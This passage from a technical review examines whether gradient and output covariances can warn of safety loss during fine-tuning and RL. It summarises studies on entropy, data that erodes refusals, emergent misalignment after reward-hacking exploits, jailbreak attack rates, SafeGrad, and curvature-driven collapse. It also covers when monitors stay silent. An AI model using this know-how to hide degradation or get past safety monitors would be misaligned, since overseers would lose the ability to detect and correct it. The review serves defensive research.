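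In practice this growth is uneven, because training can't directly reinforce an exploit in a round where it doesn't appear. Training can still reinforce the exploit indirectly by reinforcing similar answers, and the output covariance then gives no warning.

EleutherAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate how often a model produces exploits while they are still rare. Its researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits that include no reasoning, have the copy write reasoning, and use that reasoning to begin the original model's answers. These openings elicit more exploits than openings from unrelated models do, and the researchers use importance sampling to correct for the fact that the original model did not write them. Early in training, however, the corrected estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. The method could supply examples of misbehaviour for developers to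 score, but a covariance based on its early estimates would be far too small.

### Policy entropy as a test case

The most thoroughly tested prediction of this kind concerns entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Researchers track entropy because a model that becomes too certain stops trying new approaches. Entropy is the average of −log p, so the identity applies with −log p as the score. Unlike the honesty of an answer, this score changes as the model learns, but those changes average to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The result is

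dH/dt = −Cov(log p, dz/dt)

Here dz/dt is the advantage under the natural gradient and the advantage times p under the plain gradient. Entropy falls when training rewards tokens that are already likely. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under the natural gradient, a reward of 1 for only the likely token lowers entropy at a rate of 0.22, and a reward of 1 for only the unlikely token raises it at the same rate.

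Cui and colleagues derived this relationship for language models and trained 11 base models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and coding. The first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the total decline in entropy. They report that the covariance stayed mostly positive and that its values and the changes in entropy "matched exactly".

Later tests gave mixed results. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in five settings and recorded both the natural and plain forms of the covariance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six algorithms and compared saved checkpoints. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimated each token's effect on entropy from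 its advantage and the model's next-token probabilities, then summed the estimates over training.

| Study | How it obtained the logit changes | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Assumed from the advantages | Changes from step to step | Rank correlations "generally small" |
| YSS and colleagues | Calculated from the advantages | Running total of predicted changes against entropy, up to the collapse of training | Rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95, ordinary correlations of 0.52 to 0.94 |
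| Yu and colleagues | Apparently measured between checkpoints | Changes between saved checkpoints | Correct sign in 42 of 44 cases, R² of 0.937 |

These studies tested different things. Yu and colleagues describe their analysis as "finite-difference", which suggests that they measured how the logits changed between two checkpoints and put those changes into the formula. If so, their result confirms that the first-order formula accurately converts logit changes into entropy changes, with a median error of 12.7%. An early warning requires rewards to predict the logit changes, which this result doesn't show.

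The count of correct signs is also weaker evidence if entropy fell in nearly every interval, since always predicting a decrease would then score well. The R² and the slope of 0.993 are better evidence.

The 44 comparisons also leave out the one run of 12 that failed. In that run, a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. In most updates during the failure, answers to the same prompt all received the same reward. A covariance with reward would have been zero for those updates, so it would have given developers no warning from them.

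Jin and colleagues started from the advantages, as a real monitor would, and found little correlation. They suggest that the theory fails because it assumes plain gradient steps, whereas they trained with AdamW, which rescales the update to each weight, but they didn't test this explanation. Clipping is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the correlations were also weak when they made only one update per batch. In that case, the model being updated was still the one that had written the answers, so clipping should have had little or no effect.

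Another possible cause is that training can't adjust each token's logit independently. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive the first-order change in entropy for any network under a plain gradient step. Their formula contains the inner product of the log-probability gradients for every pair of tokens. It reduces to a simple covariance if those inner products are zero for different tokens, but in a real network they generally aren't, because the tokens share nearly all the weights.

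The advantage-based estimates of YSS and colleagues also ignore these interactions, but they tracked the measured entropy. Part of the difference is that random errors tend to cancel when many steps are added up. But two running totals that drift in the same direction will correlate strongly even if the step-by-step predictions are poor, so those correlations overstate how accurate any single estimate is.

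Experiments that change the updates provide stronger evidence for the mechanism. YSS and colleagues started from four training set-ups in which entropy surged and rewards collapsed. When they left out the tokens they estimated would strongly raise entropy, training stayed stable in all four. When they also left out the tokens they estimated would strongly lower it, training collapsed earlier than it had originally. For Gemma3-4B on one mathematics dataset, the collapse came at about step 250 instead of step 500.

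Jin and colleagues compared ignoring a small share of tokens with high covariance to ignoring the same share of randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages. Final entropy was 0.21 with the first method, 0.06 with the second, and 0.02 with ordinary GRPO. The covariance therefore helps identify which tokens drive entropy, even though it predicted individual steps poorly in the same study.

These results suggest that a safety monitor should average readings over many steps rather than raise an alarm after a single one. A misbehaviour flag is also harder to work with than entropy. Software can calculate entropy exactly from the probabilities of every possible next token, but a flag covers a whole answer, depends on a judge and exists only for answers the model wrote.

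### Classifying pairs of rewards

Developers sometimes train a model on a task reward and a safety reward together. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) classify pairs of rewards as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict, and call for an empirical way to decide which class a pair belongs to. One candidate is the output covariance between the two rewards, which is positive for an aligned pair, near zero for an orthogonal pair and negative for a pair in conflict.

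A negative covariance doesn't necessarily mean that safety will fall. If training uses the sum of a task reward R₁ and a safety reward R₂, the average safety reward changes at the rate

Cov(R₁ + R₂, R₂) = Cov(R₁, R₂) + Var(R₂)

Safety therefore falls only if the conflict outweighs the variance of the safety reward. Giving the safety reward a larger weight makes this less likely.

The covariance also describes only the answers the model currently writes. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 50 solve the task by cheating, 49 are honest but fail, and one is honest and succeeds. Each answer gets 1 point for success and 1 for honesty. The covariance between the two rewards is −0.245, close to the lowest possible value of −0.25. But the honest success earns 2 points and every other answer earns 1, so training reinforces only that kind of answer, and the conflict between the rewards disappears as such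 answers become more common.

If the sample missed the rare answer that satisfies both rewards, all the totals would be equal and training would change nothing. Developers who classify a pair of rewards before training should therefore look for such answers and repeat the measurement as the model changes.

### Effects on other answers and other prompts

The simple identity treats each answer as independent of the rest. In a real network, an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. For a plain gradient step, the argument that Petrenko and colleagues apply to entropy also works for a safety score:

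dS/dt = average over pairs (y, y′) of A(y) × m(y′) × [∇log p(y) · ∇log p(y′)]

In each pair, y is an answer from training and y′ is an answer whose safety matters. The right-hand side is the gradient covariance, written in terms of sampled answers. The bracket is the inner product of the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which is an entry of the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). The output covariance includes only the effect of each answer on itself.

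The missing terms can be large even within one prompt. Correctness always has a positive covariance with a reward for being correct, so the simple identity predicts that correct answers will become more common. Yet when Li and colleagues trained their agents, the average log-probability of correct attempts fell during part of training. They attribute the fall to updates that made incorrect attempts less likely, because those attempts had internal activations similar to those of correct ones. The average would also fall if the model spread its probability over a wider variety of correct attempts, so we can't tell from the log-probabilities alone whether correct answers became less common.

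Li and colleagues also added a loss term that pushes the activations of correct and incorrect attempts apart. As their explanation predicts, this raised the success rate of a Llama model from 0%, after ordinary training had collapsed, to 79.69%.

The greater limitation is that the output covariance contains no pairs in which y answers a training prompt and y′ answers a prompt outside the batch. The formula still holds for such pairs, and whether safety changes on the other prompt depends on the kernel entries between the two sets of answers.

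Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which this effect is extreme. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers science questions correctly when the prompt is labeled A and refuses the same questions when it is labeled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

Reinforcement learning on prompts labelled A, with a reward for correct answers, then raised accuracy on those prompts from 0.40 to 0.63. Accuracy on prompts labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero because the model now answered almost every question as Alice. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and in a version of the experiment where the characters reasoned in different languages instead of having different names.

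A monitor that tracked correct answers in the training batch would have shown steady improvement. One that tracked the name "Alice" would have shown a clear covariance with reward, about 0.15 if Alice answers 60% of the A questions correctly and Bob answers none correctly. To recognise the danger, developers would still have needed to know how Alice behaves on B prompts. Barzdukas and colleagues designed the characters to produce this failure, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often it does.

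More realistic training can also change a model's behavior on prompts it wasn't trained on. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, describe a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to exploit flaws in the company's reinforcement learning tasks became misaligned more broadly. Measuring the covariance between reward and cheating could have shown that training was reinforcing the exploits, but it could not by itself have predicted the broader misalignment.

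Developers can cover other prompts by returning to gradients, even if the score isn't differentiable. Han and Hu write the gradient of the expected reward as the covariance, over sampled answers, between the reward and ∇log p(y). The same formula gives the gradient of any expected score. Developers can sample answers to a separate set of safety prompts, use the judge's scores in place of rewards, and obtain ∇s for the rate of safe answers instead of a proxy. The inner product of ∇s with the weight update then includes the kernel entries that the output covariance leaves out. This method requires an extra backward pass and many samples, and it gives no signal if every sampled answer to a safety prompt gets the same score.

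## Evidence from fine-tuning experiments

Experiments on gradient conflict test three separate claims. The first is that gradients can rank training data by how much it will damage safety. The second is that conflict explains why safety collapses, so a run without conflict would stay safe. The third, which a covariance monitor relies on, is that measurements taken during a run give warning before the model's behaviour changes. Most of the published evidence concerns the first claim.

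The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

### Ranking data before training

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched harmless data for the examples that most weaken a model's safety. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an ASR of 0% before fine-tuning, and two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. As anchors they took ten requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful and a safe response. For every ordinary example z, they computed the gradient of the loss over the first ten tokens of the answer and scaled it to length 1, giving g(z). The example's score was

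g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

where g_harm and g_safe are the average scaled gradients for the harmful and the safe responses.

Apart from scaling, this score is the gradient covariance with its sign reversed. Let s be the margin, the log-probability of the safe response minus that of the harmful one. The gradient of a response's loss is minus the gradient of its log-probability, so ∇s = g_harm − g_safe, and the score is ∇s·g(z). Training on the highest-scoring examples conflicts most with increasing the margin.

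He and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples at a time, with five random seeds for each choice of data, and tested it on 520 harmful requests.

| 100 training examples | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest gradient score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest gradient score | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Hidden states most similar to harmful examples | 71.0% | 31.8% |

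For comparison, fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.8%. The paper's headline ASR of above 70% comes from comparing hidden states (the model's internal activations) rather than gradients. The gradient ranking did better on Dolly, although its results there had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs.

The safe anchors were essential. When He and colleagues scored examples only by their similarity to harmful responses, the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the highest-ranked. On Dolly the figures were 47.9% and 4.9%, so the ranking was backwards on both datasets. Using only harmful anchors amounts to measuring safety by the negative log-probability of a harmful response. Any change that affects harmful and safe responses alike then counts as a change in safety, whereas the margin between the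 two cancels much of it. He and colleagues suspected confounding factors of this general kind but did not identify them.

The measured cosines show the same weakness. Random samples had an average cosine of −0.04 with the harmful gradients, so the first training step on them should have made the harmful responses less likely, and a monitor with only harmful anchors would have given no warning at the start. Training on random samples nevertheless raised the ASR from zero to 13.0% on Alpaca and 8.2% on Dolly.

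Format explained part of the signal. Of the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, 45 asked for a list. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers of randomly chosen examples as lists, for instance by adding "1." at the start, the ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that such data train the model to open with something other than a refusal. Format can't explain the whole signal, because the ranking also worked within GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the 100 highest-scoring problems gave an ASR of 53.4%, compared with 41.0% for random problems and 19.4% for the lowest-scoring ones, while mathematical accuracy after training was almost the same in all three cases.

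*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) proposes a different account, in which models lose their safety by overfitting to a narrow set of similar examples. Its experiment sorted Alpaca into 20 groups by hidden state and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a group of list questions. These examples were chosen without harmful anchors, yet the trained model had a harmfulness score of 56.3%, compared with 40.7% after training on the 100 examples whose hidden states were closest to harmful ones. On Dolly, the scores were 68.7% and 52.3%. The comparison did not include the gradient ranking, and the Alpaca result could be due to the lists rather than the similarity of the examples. The experiment does show that data can be very damaging for reasons that have little to do with resembling harmful answers.

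### Whether a ranking holds across a whole dataset

Wang and colleagues, in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested whether a score they call SQSD could rank thousands of examples correctly, which is harder than finding the worst 100. The score uses their danger direction, which is the change in weights from training a model on harmful data, and a matching safety direction from training it to prefer safe answers. An example's score is the distance that one training step on it would move the weights along the danger direction, minus the distance along the safety direction. They scale the step to length 1 within each weight matrix because short answers produce large gradients that would otherwise dominate the ranking.

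To check the scores, they selected five groups of 1,000 examples, from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. A good ranking should give a steadily falling ASR. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on Dolly:

| Ranking | Group 1 (highest risk) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 (lowest risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
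| He and colleagues' gradient score | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |

SQSD ordered the groups correctly in 10 of 12 settings, which covered three models, two datasets and two danger directions. The older gradient score did so in one of six settings, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly. The comparison may be unfair to the older score, because Wang and colleagues subtracted the similarity to two sets of safe anchors, whereas the formula He and colleagues published subtracts one. With two, anything the harmful and safe responses have in common no longer cancels.

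SQSD's record is also weaker than it looks. It works best at weights where safety is sensitive to movement along the chosen direction, and Wang and colleagues found those weights by fine-tuning the model in a pilot run until its safety had deteriorated. At a less sensitive starting point, the riskiest group in the table gave an ASR of only 38.4%, and the groups no longer followed the predicted order. In three of the 12 settings, Wang and colleagues passed over the most sensitive checkpoint because its scores didn't predict the damage consistently, and choosing checkpoints by their results favours the method. Without those three settings, SQSD ordered the groups correctly in seven of nine.

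A much simpler method, which used a reward model to score each example's text without computing gradients, separated the highest and lowest groups nearly as well as SQSD. The average gap was 43.8 percentage points, compared with 49.9 for SQSD. The reward model was poor at ordering the groups in between. If a property visible in the text accounts for most of the gap, the gradients add less than the headline results suggest.

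SQSD scores computed with Qwen3-8B correctly ordered the groups for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Developers could therefore score a dataset once with a small model and use the scores to clean the data for other models. This transfer also suggests that the scores reflect stable properties of the examples, whereas a monitor has to detect changes in one particular model.

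### Removing risky data from a large dataset

Reddy and colleagues ranked every example in the Tulu 3 dataset by its gradient similarity to 43,469 unsafe responses, using SimpleLoRIF, their compressed form of the measure. They removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely and called the rest SafeTulu. They then fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu, with three random seeds each, and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request.

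| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| 20% removed at random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a judge model | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR for every model. Against a second attack, which leads the model towards a harmful topic over several turns, it lowered the ASR by 3.0 to 6.7 points. The models did not consistently refuse harmless requests more often, and their scores on general tests were mostly similar. Removing data at random, as a control, accounted for 2.0 of the 4.7 points gained on Llama 3.1 8B.

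This is good evidence that gradient similarity carries information about safety in realistic training data, but it is less clear what the similarity measures. The filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 that teach models to handle harmful requests. One removed example that Reddy and colleagues print is a plain refusal of a request for illegal pornography. Training on a refusal is unlikely to make a model comply, so the filter seems to select examples partly by subject matter. Like the unreliable version of He and colleagues' score, it has no safe anchors to correct for this.

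For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell from 38.0% to 30.3% as the share of data removed rose to 20%, but it was 39.0% when 40% was removed. Reddy and colleagues infer that beyond 20% the filter starts removing data that supports safety. Whatever the cause, the scores do not reliably estimate each example's effect, and a monitor would need reliable estimates to add the effects up.

### Gradients before and after misalignment

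Reddy and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, models that learn to write insecure code then give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. If gradients could reveal this connection in advance, researchers could use them to detect a danger that is very hard to see in the data.

The test used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. Reddy and colleagues took two models that others had already fine-tuned on the insecure code, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a Mistral model with 24 billion. They collected clearly harmful answers from each model to questions unrelated to programming. They scored every code example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers. The AUC here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one.

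| Model used to compute gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The two figures that Reddy and colleagues emphasise, 0.865 and 0.604, come from models that were already misaligned. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model was barely better than chance. The Mistral model was worse than chance, so a developer who used it to choose the safer dataset would have tended to pick the insecure code. Four smaller Qwen models were also close to chance before fine-tuning, with AUCs between 0.507 and 0.590.

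These results support using gradients to investigate a model that has gone wrong, but not to predict that one will, at least from the starting weights. The signal must appear at some point during fine-tuning, and a monitor's value depends on whether that happens before or after the harmful answers appear. Measuring the AUC at intermediate checkpoints would show which comes first, but Reddy and colleagues report it only for the start and end of fine-tuning.

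The misaligned Mistral model gave nearly the same AUC with Qwen's harmful answers as with its own, but the misaligned Qwen model gave a strongly reversed AUC of 0.247 with Mistral's answers. An anchor set written by one model can therefore give misleading readings on another, which is a risk for teams that want to reuse a standard set of harmful responses.

### Whether conflict explains the collapse

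If conflict causes the loss of safety, removing the conflict should prevent it. Yi and colleagues tried this with SafeGrad. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples of a sentiment-classification task, replacing a varying share of them with harmful requests and answers. They then measured the cosine between the training gradient and the gradient of a safety loss, which is negative when the two conflict. The cosine was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, −0.09 when half was and −0.16 when all of it was.

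When the inner product is negative, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the training gradient:

g′_user = g_user − (g_user·g_align / |g_align|²) g_align

Here g_user is the gradient of the training loss and g_align that of the safety loss. Projection removes the part of g_user that lies along g_align. The projected gradient is at right angles to g_align, so a step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. In the two-weight example, g_user = (0.3, 0.4), and ∇s = (0.5, −0.2) gives g_align = (−0.5, 0.2). Their inner product is −0.07 and |g_align|² is 0.29, so the projected gradient is about (0.179, 0.448). Because the conflict is weak, a step along the projected gradient still reduces the training loss by about 93% as much as the original step.

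After ordinary fine-tuning on data that was 25% harmful, the model gave unsafe responses to 53.8% of harmful prompts. SafeGrad reduced this rate to 4.2%, while accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at about 94%. It achieved similar results with Llama and Qwen models.

The projection may not deserve the credit, because SafeGrad also trains the model to be safe. Its full update is

g_final = g′_user + ρg_align

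with ρ set to 1. Suppose we skipped the projection and simply added the two gradients. The safety loss would still fall, to first order, whenever |g_align|² is larger than the size of the conflict. At a cosine of −0.05, that only requires the safety gradient to be more than a twentieth as long as the training gradient. The projection would matter more near the start of the run, when the model is still close to its trusted reference and the safety gradient is very small.

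Yi and colleagues did not report a decisive test, which would add the same safety gradient with and without the projection. The nearest comparison is with a defence that mixes safety examples into the training data. With 20% harmful data, that defence left 32.7% of responses unsafe, while a version of SafeGrad with an ordinary refusal loss left 11.7%. However, mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 others gives them roughly a tenth of the influence on training, whereas SafeGrad adds a full safety gradient at every step. The experiment shows that adding a safety gradient and using the projection work together, but it doesn't show that conflict between the gradients caused the damage.

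*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against conflict as the explanation. If conflict is necessary for collapse, a model fine-tuned on examples with little conflict should stay safe. The researchers tested this on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the released model, with an ASR of 6.2%, and two with extra safety training, both at 0%. They fine-tuned each on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or from the bottom of one of two published rankings.

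| Starting model | Random examples | Least similar to harmful data | Lowest outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Safety collapsed in every case, so a low ranking at the start did not prevent it. But when examples were ranked by similarity to harmful data, the lowest-ranked ones did less damage than random ones for all three models, by 9 to 29 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the collapse is but isn't necessary for it. This is more cautious than their introduction, which says that low-conflict and random data caused comparable damage.

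Neither ranking measures conflict with safety well. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the first compares each example only with harmful responses. This version had already failed for He and colleagues, whose lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 53.1%, almost the same as in the new experiment. Adding safe anchors had cut that figure to 3.8%, but Guo and colleagues do not report testing the improved version.

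The outlier score, called Self-Inf-N, doesn't involve safety at all. According to Wang and colleagues, it combines the inner product of an example's gradient with itself and the length of the response:

log(|g|² + 1) + log(length + 1)

A low score therefore means a small gradient and a short answer. The selected examples did more damage than random ones in only one condition (70.6% against 63.4%), which used this score. This result is evidence that such examples can be dangerous, but it doesn't tell us about conflict. The seven-point difference could also be noise, since each experiment used only two random seeds.

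The training was unusually harsh for such a small dataset. Guo and colleagues updated all of the model's weights for five passes over the 100 examples, or 25 steps in batches of 20. Fine-tuning the released model this way on random Alpaca data cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0. Training that does this much general damage may break refusals regardless of the data. Training on the same number of examples with LoRA left the MMLU score at 68.2 and lowered the ASR to 2.4%.

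Harsh training explains only part of the loss of refusals. Full training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised its ASR from 7.3% to 63.6% but lowered its MMLU score by less than five points. Even with LoRA, 5,000 Alpaca examples raised the released Llama model's ASR to 44.8%, while its MMLU score fell by only about three points. Ordinary data can therefore severely weaken refusals while leaving general ability mostly intact. Guo and colleagues ran the conflict test only with full training on Llama, so it remains open whether low-conflict data would be safe under gentler conditions.

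Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of data matters much more in those conditions. They fine-tuned the same Llama model with LoRA and included the same set of harmful prompts among their tests. After training on 1,000 Dolly examples, the ASR was 90.0% for the group with the highest SQSD scores and 2.8% for the group with the lowest. The two studies used different judges and amounts of data, and SQSD is not a plain measure of conflict at the starting weights. Still, the contrast makes it unlikely that all harmless data is equally dangerous.

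What Guo and colleagues measured also differs from what the first-order identity predicts. They ranked the examples by gradients at the starting weights, then took 25 large steps, so conflict could have been low at first and grown as the weights changed. A monitor would have recomputed the gradients during training and might have detected the increase, but they did not log conflict during the runs. Their result is evidence against using one initial reading to declare a dataset safe, but it does not test continuous monitoring. They themselves attribute the collapse to changes in curvature near the model's output.

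### Readings taken during a run

Testing whether a monitor gives early warning requires recording its readings and the model's behaviour in the same run, both in runs where safety holds and in runs where it fails. He et al. and Guo et al. measured conflict only at the starting weights, and Reddy et al. compared models before and after training. Yi et al. and Wang et al. came closer because they took measurements during training.

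Yi and colleagues logged the cosine throughout a SafeGrad run with 25% harmful data. It was persistently negative before each projection, but the projection and the added safety gradient protected the model, and its harmfulness stayed low. Two other defences failed on the same mixture, with harmfulness rising steadily, but the paper shows no cosines for those runs. We therefore can't compare when the first alarm would have occurred with when behaviour deteriorated. A cosine that is negative from the start also gives no further warning later in training.

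The cosine may also miss smaller amounts of harmful data. Ordinary fine-tuning with 5% harmful data produced unsafe responses to 34.9% of prompts. Yi and colleagues report cosines only for 0% and 25% harmful data. If the cosine falls in a straight line between them, from 0.02 to −0.05, it would be about +0.006 at 5%. The average cosine would then still be positive, which is slightly reassuring, while the model lost much of its safety. The share of unsafe responses levelled off at around 54% once a fifth of the data was harmful, but the cosine continued to fall, so its size was a poor guide to the amount of damage.

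Openly harmful data is also an easy case because developers could find most of it by reading it. A monitor would be more valuable for data that looks harmless, but Yi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.02 for such data, and therefore no conflict. They do not report whether safety fell in that case.

Wang and colleagues studied harmless-looking data directly. Instead of a gradient covariance, they tracked how far the weights had moved along the danger direction since the start of training:

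p(t) = (w_t − w₀)·v

where v is the danger direction scaled to length 1. This distance grew throughout training in all six combinations of three models and two datasets, while a safety score fell. Moving the weights artificially along the danger direction also lowered the safety score in all three models, so the direction does affect behaviour.

In five of the six combinations, safety declined slowly and then collapsed after much of the movement had happened. An alarm based on the distance moved could therefore have gone off during the slow phase. But every run in the comparison lost some safety, so the experiment can't show how often this method would give a false alarm. The danger direction comes from training a model to give harmful answers, which also teaches it to answer in a particular style, so ordinary fine-tuning might move the weights along that direction even when safety is unaffected.

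A fixed threshold would be hard to choose. On Dolly, Qwen3-8B had moved about 6 units when its safety began to collapse, and its score ended below 1.0. On 3,000 Alpaca examples, the same model moved about 8 units and ended with a score of 3.8. An alarm set at 6 units would have gone off in both runs, although the damage was far greater on Dolly.

The choice of reference direction mattered even more than the threshold. Wang and colleagues obtained a safety direction by training the model to prefer safe answers, and movement along it stayed near zero or slightly negative in all six combinations. Developers who tracked only that direction would have seen almost no movement while the model's safety collapsed.

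## Why safety can fall when the measured covariance is near zero

When the gradient covariance is near zero, the next small step will hardly change safety, but the next thousand steps can still change it a lot because both gradients change as the weights move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, by Springer, Lee and colleagues, argues that this is why harmless data can break a model's refusals. It proposes that fine-tuning can start with no first-order effect on safety, and that the curvature of the training loss then turns the updates towards weight changes that damage safety.

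### A model that starts at its safest point

Springer and colleagues measure safety, s, as the average log-probability of ideal responses to a set of prompts. They assume that the starting model already gives every response its ideal probability. This puts s at a maximum, so ∇s is zero. The gradient covariance −∇s·∇L is therefore zero for any training data, whether poetry or instructions for making weapons.

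Any damage must come from the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a small total weight change Δw, the fall in s is approximately

½ Δwᵀ F Δw

where F is the Fisher information matrix computed on the safety prompts. If F has curvature 8 along some direction, moving the weights by 0.1 along it lowers s by 0.04. Moving by 0.1 the opposite way lowers s by the same amount, because every path from a peak leads down.

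Whether a real model starts at such a peak depends on the choice of s. If s is the negative KL divergence from the starting model, it always does. If s is the log-probability of a refusal, the model starts near the peak when it almost always gives that refusal. If s is the margin between a refusal and a compliant response, there is no natural maximum because training can always widen the gap. The gradient of s therefore need not vanish. Developers who monitor a margin can avoid a zero gradient, but they will still measure zero covariance if ∇s and ∇L are at right angles.

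### The Alignment Instability Condition

A random update to a model's weights would probably do little damage to safety. If safety depends on 1,000 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, only about one eight-millionth of a random update's squared length lies along them. Springer and colleagues argue that real updates aren't random, and they list three properties that together make damage build up, a combination they call the Alignment Instability Condition.

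One property is low-rank sensitivity, meaning that a few directions hold nearly all of the curvature in F, so movement harms safety much more along these directions than along others, where it has almost no effect. Another is initial orthogonality, meaning that the training gradient has almost no component along those sensitive directions at the start.

The remaining property, curvature coupling, concerns how the training gradient turns. Under gradient flow, the gradient changes at the rate −H_L∇L, where H_L is the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. Coupling means that this vector has a component along the sensitive directions, with a length of at least γ after weighting by F. As a result, training that starts out avoiding the sensitive directions then turns towards them.

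A model with two weights, x and y, shows how. Both start at zero, with

s = −4x² and L = −y − xy

At first ∇s is zero and ∇L is (0, −1), so training raises y and leaves x unchanged. Once y is positive, raising x also lowers the loss, so training starts to raise x and safety falls.

### From t² drift to t⁴ damage

Let t be training time, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Expanding the path of gradient flow gives

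w(t) − w(0) = −t∇L + (t²/2)H_L∇L + terms of order t³

with ∇L and H_L taken at the start. Initial orthogonality removes the −t∇L term from the sensitive directions, which leaves (t²/2)H_L∇L. A car accelerating from rest covers distance in the same way, in proportion to the square of the time. After weighting by F, this drift has a length of at least γt²/2. Damage is half the square of that length:

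½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

In the example, H_L∇L is (1, 0) and the curvature of safety along x is 8, so γ² is 8 and the predicted damage is t⁴. Following the weights directly gives the same answer, because early in training y is about t and x is about t²/2, so s is about −t⁴. Damage is 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and about 0.06 at t = 0.5.

### What a monitor would show

If the t⁴ law held for a whole run, 1% of the final damage would be present after 32% of the run, and half of it would occur in the last 16%. The gradient covariance is the rate at which s changes, so it would grow as t³ and would be at only about 3% of its final value when 1% of the damage was present. Other starting conditions give more warning.

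| At the start of training | Damage grows as | Share of the run before 1% of the damage | Reading then, relative to its final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇s is not zero and conflicts with training | t | 1% | 100% |
| ∇s is zero, but ∇L overlaps the sensitive directions | t² | 10% | 10% |
| ∇s is zero and ∇L avoids the sensitive directions | t⁴ | 32% | 3% |

The small reading is easier to distinguish from noise than its size suggests. Under the t⁴ law, the safety gradient ∇s starts at zero and grows as t², and the batch noise in a reading is proportional to the length of that gradient. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore grows in proportion to t, and has reached 32% of its final value when the reading has reached 3%. The gradient cosine grows at the same rate as this ratio because it doesn't depend on the length of ∇s. It can therefore give a clearer early warning in this case than a fixed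 threshold on the covariance, although rounding errors may determine the direction of ∇s very close to the start.

### How far the argument reaches

Springer and colleagues call curvature-induced drift "invisible to all existing defenses". A single measurement at the start can't detect it, but a monitor that recomputes both gradients at every step detects it as it happens, because the identity ds/dt = −∇s·∇L holds along the whole path. In the example, the reading is about −4t³, and the readings add up to the full damage of t⁴. Even such a monitor can't predict this damage at the start.

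The argument against defences that keep updates away from sensitive directions also needs care, because the main theorem measures drift along the sensitive directions of the starting model. A defence that removed the components along those directions from every update would stop this drift entirely, just as holding x at zero would in the example. Such a defence fails only if the sensitive directions rotate during training, and the paper treats this rotation as a correction in an appendix.

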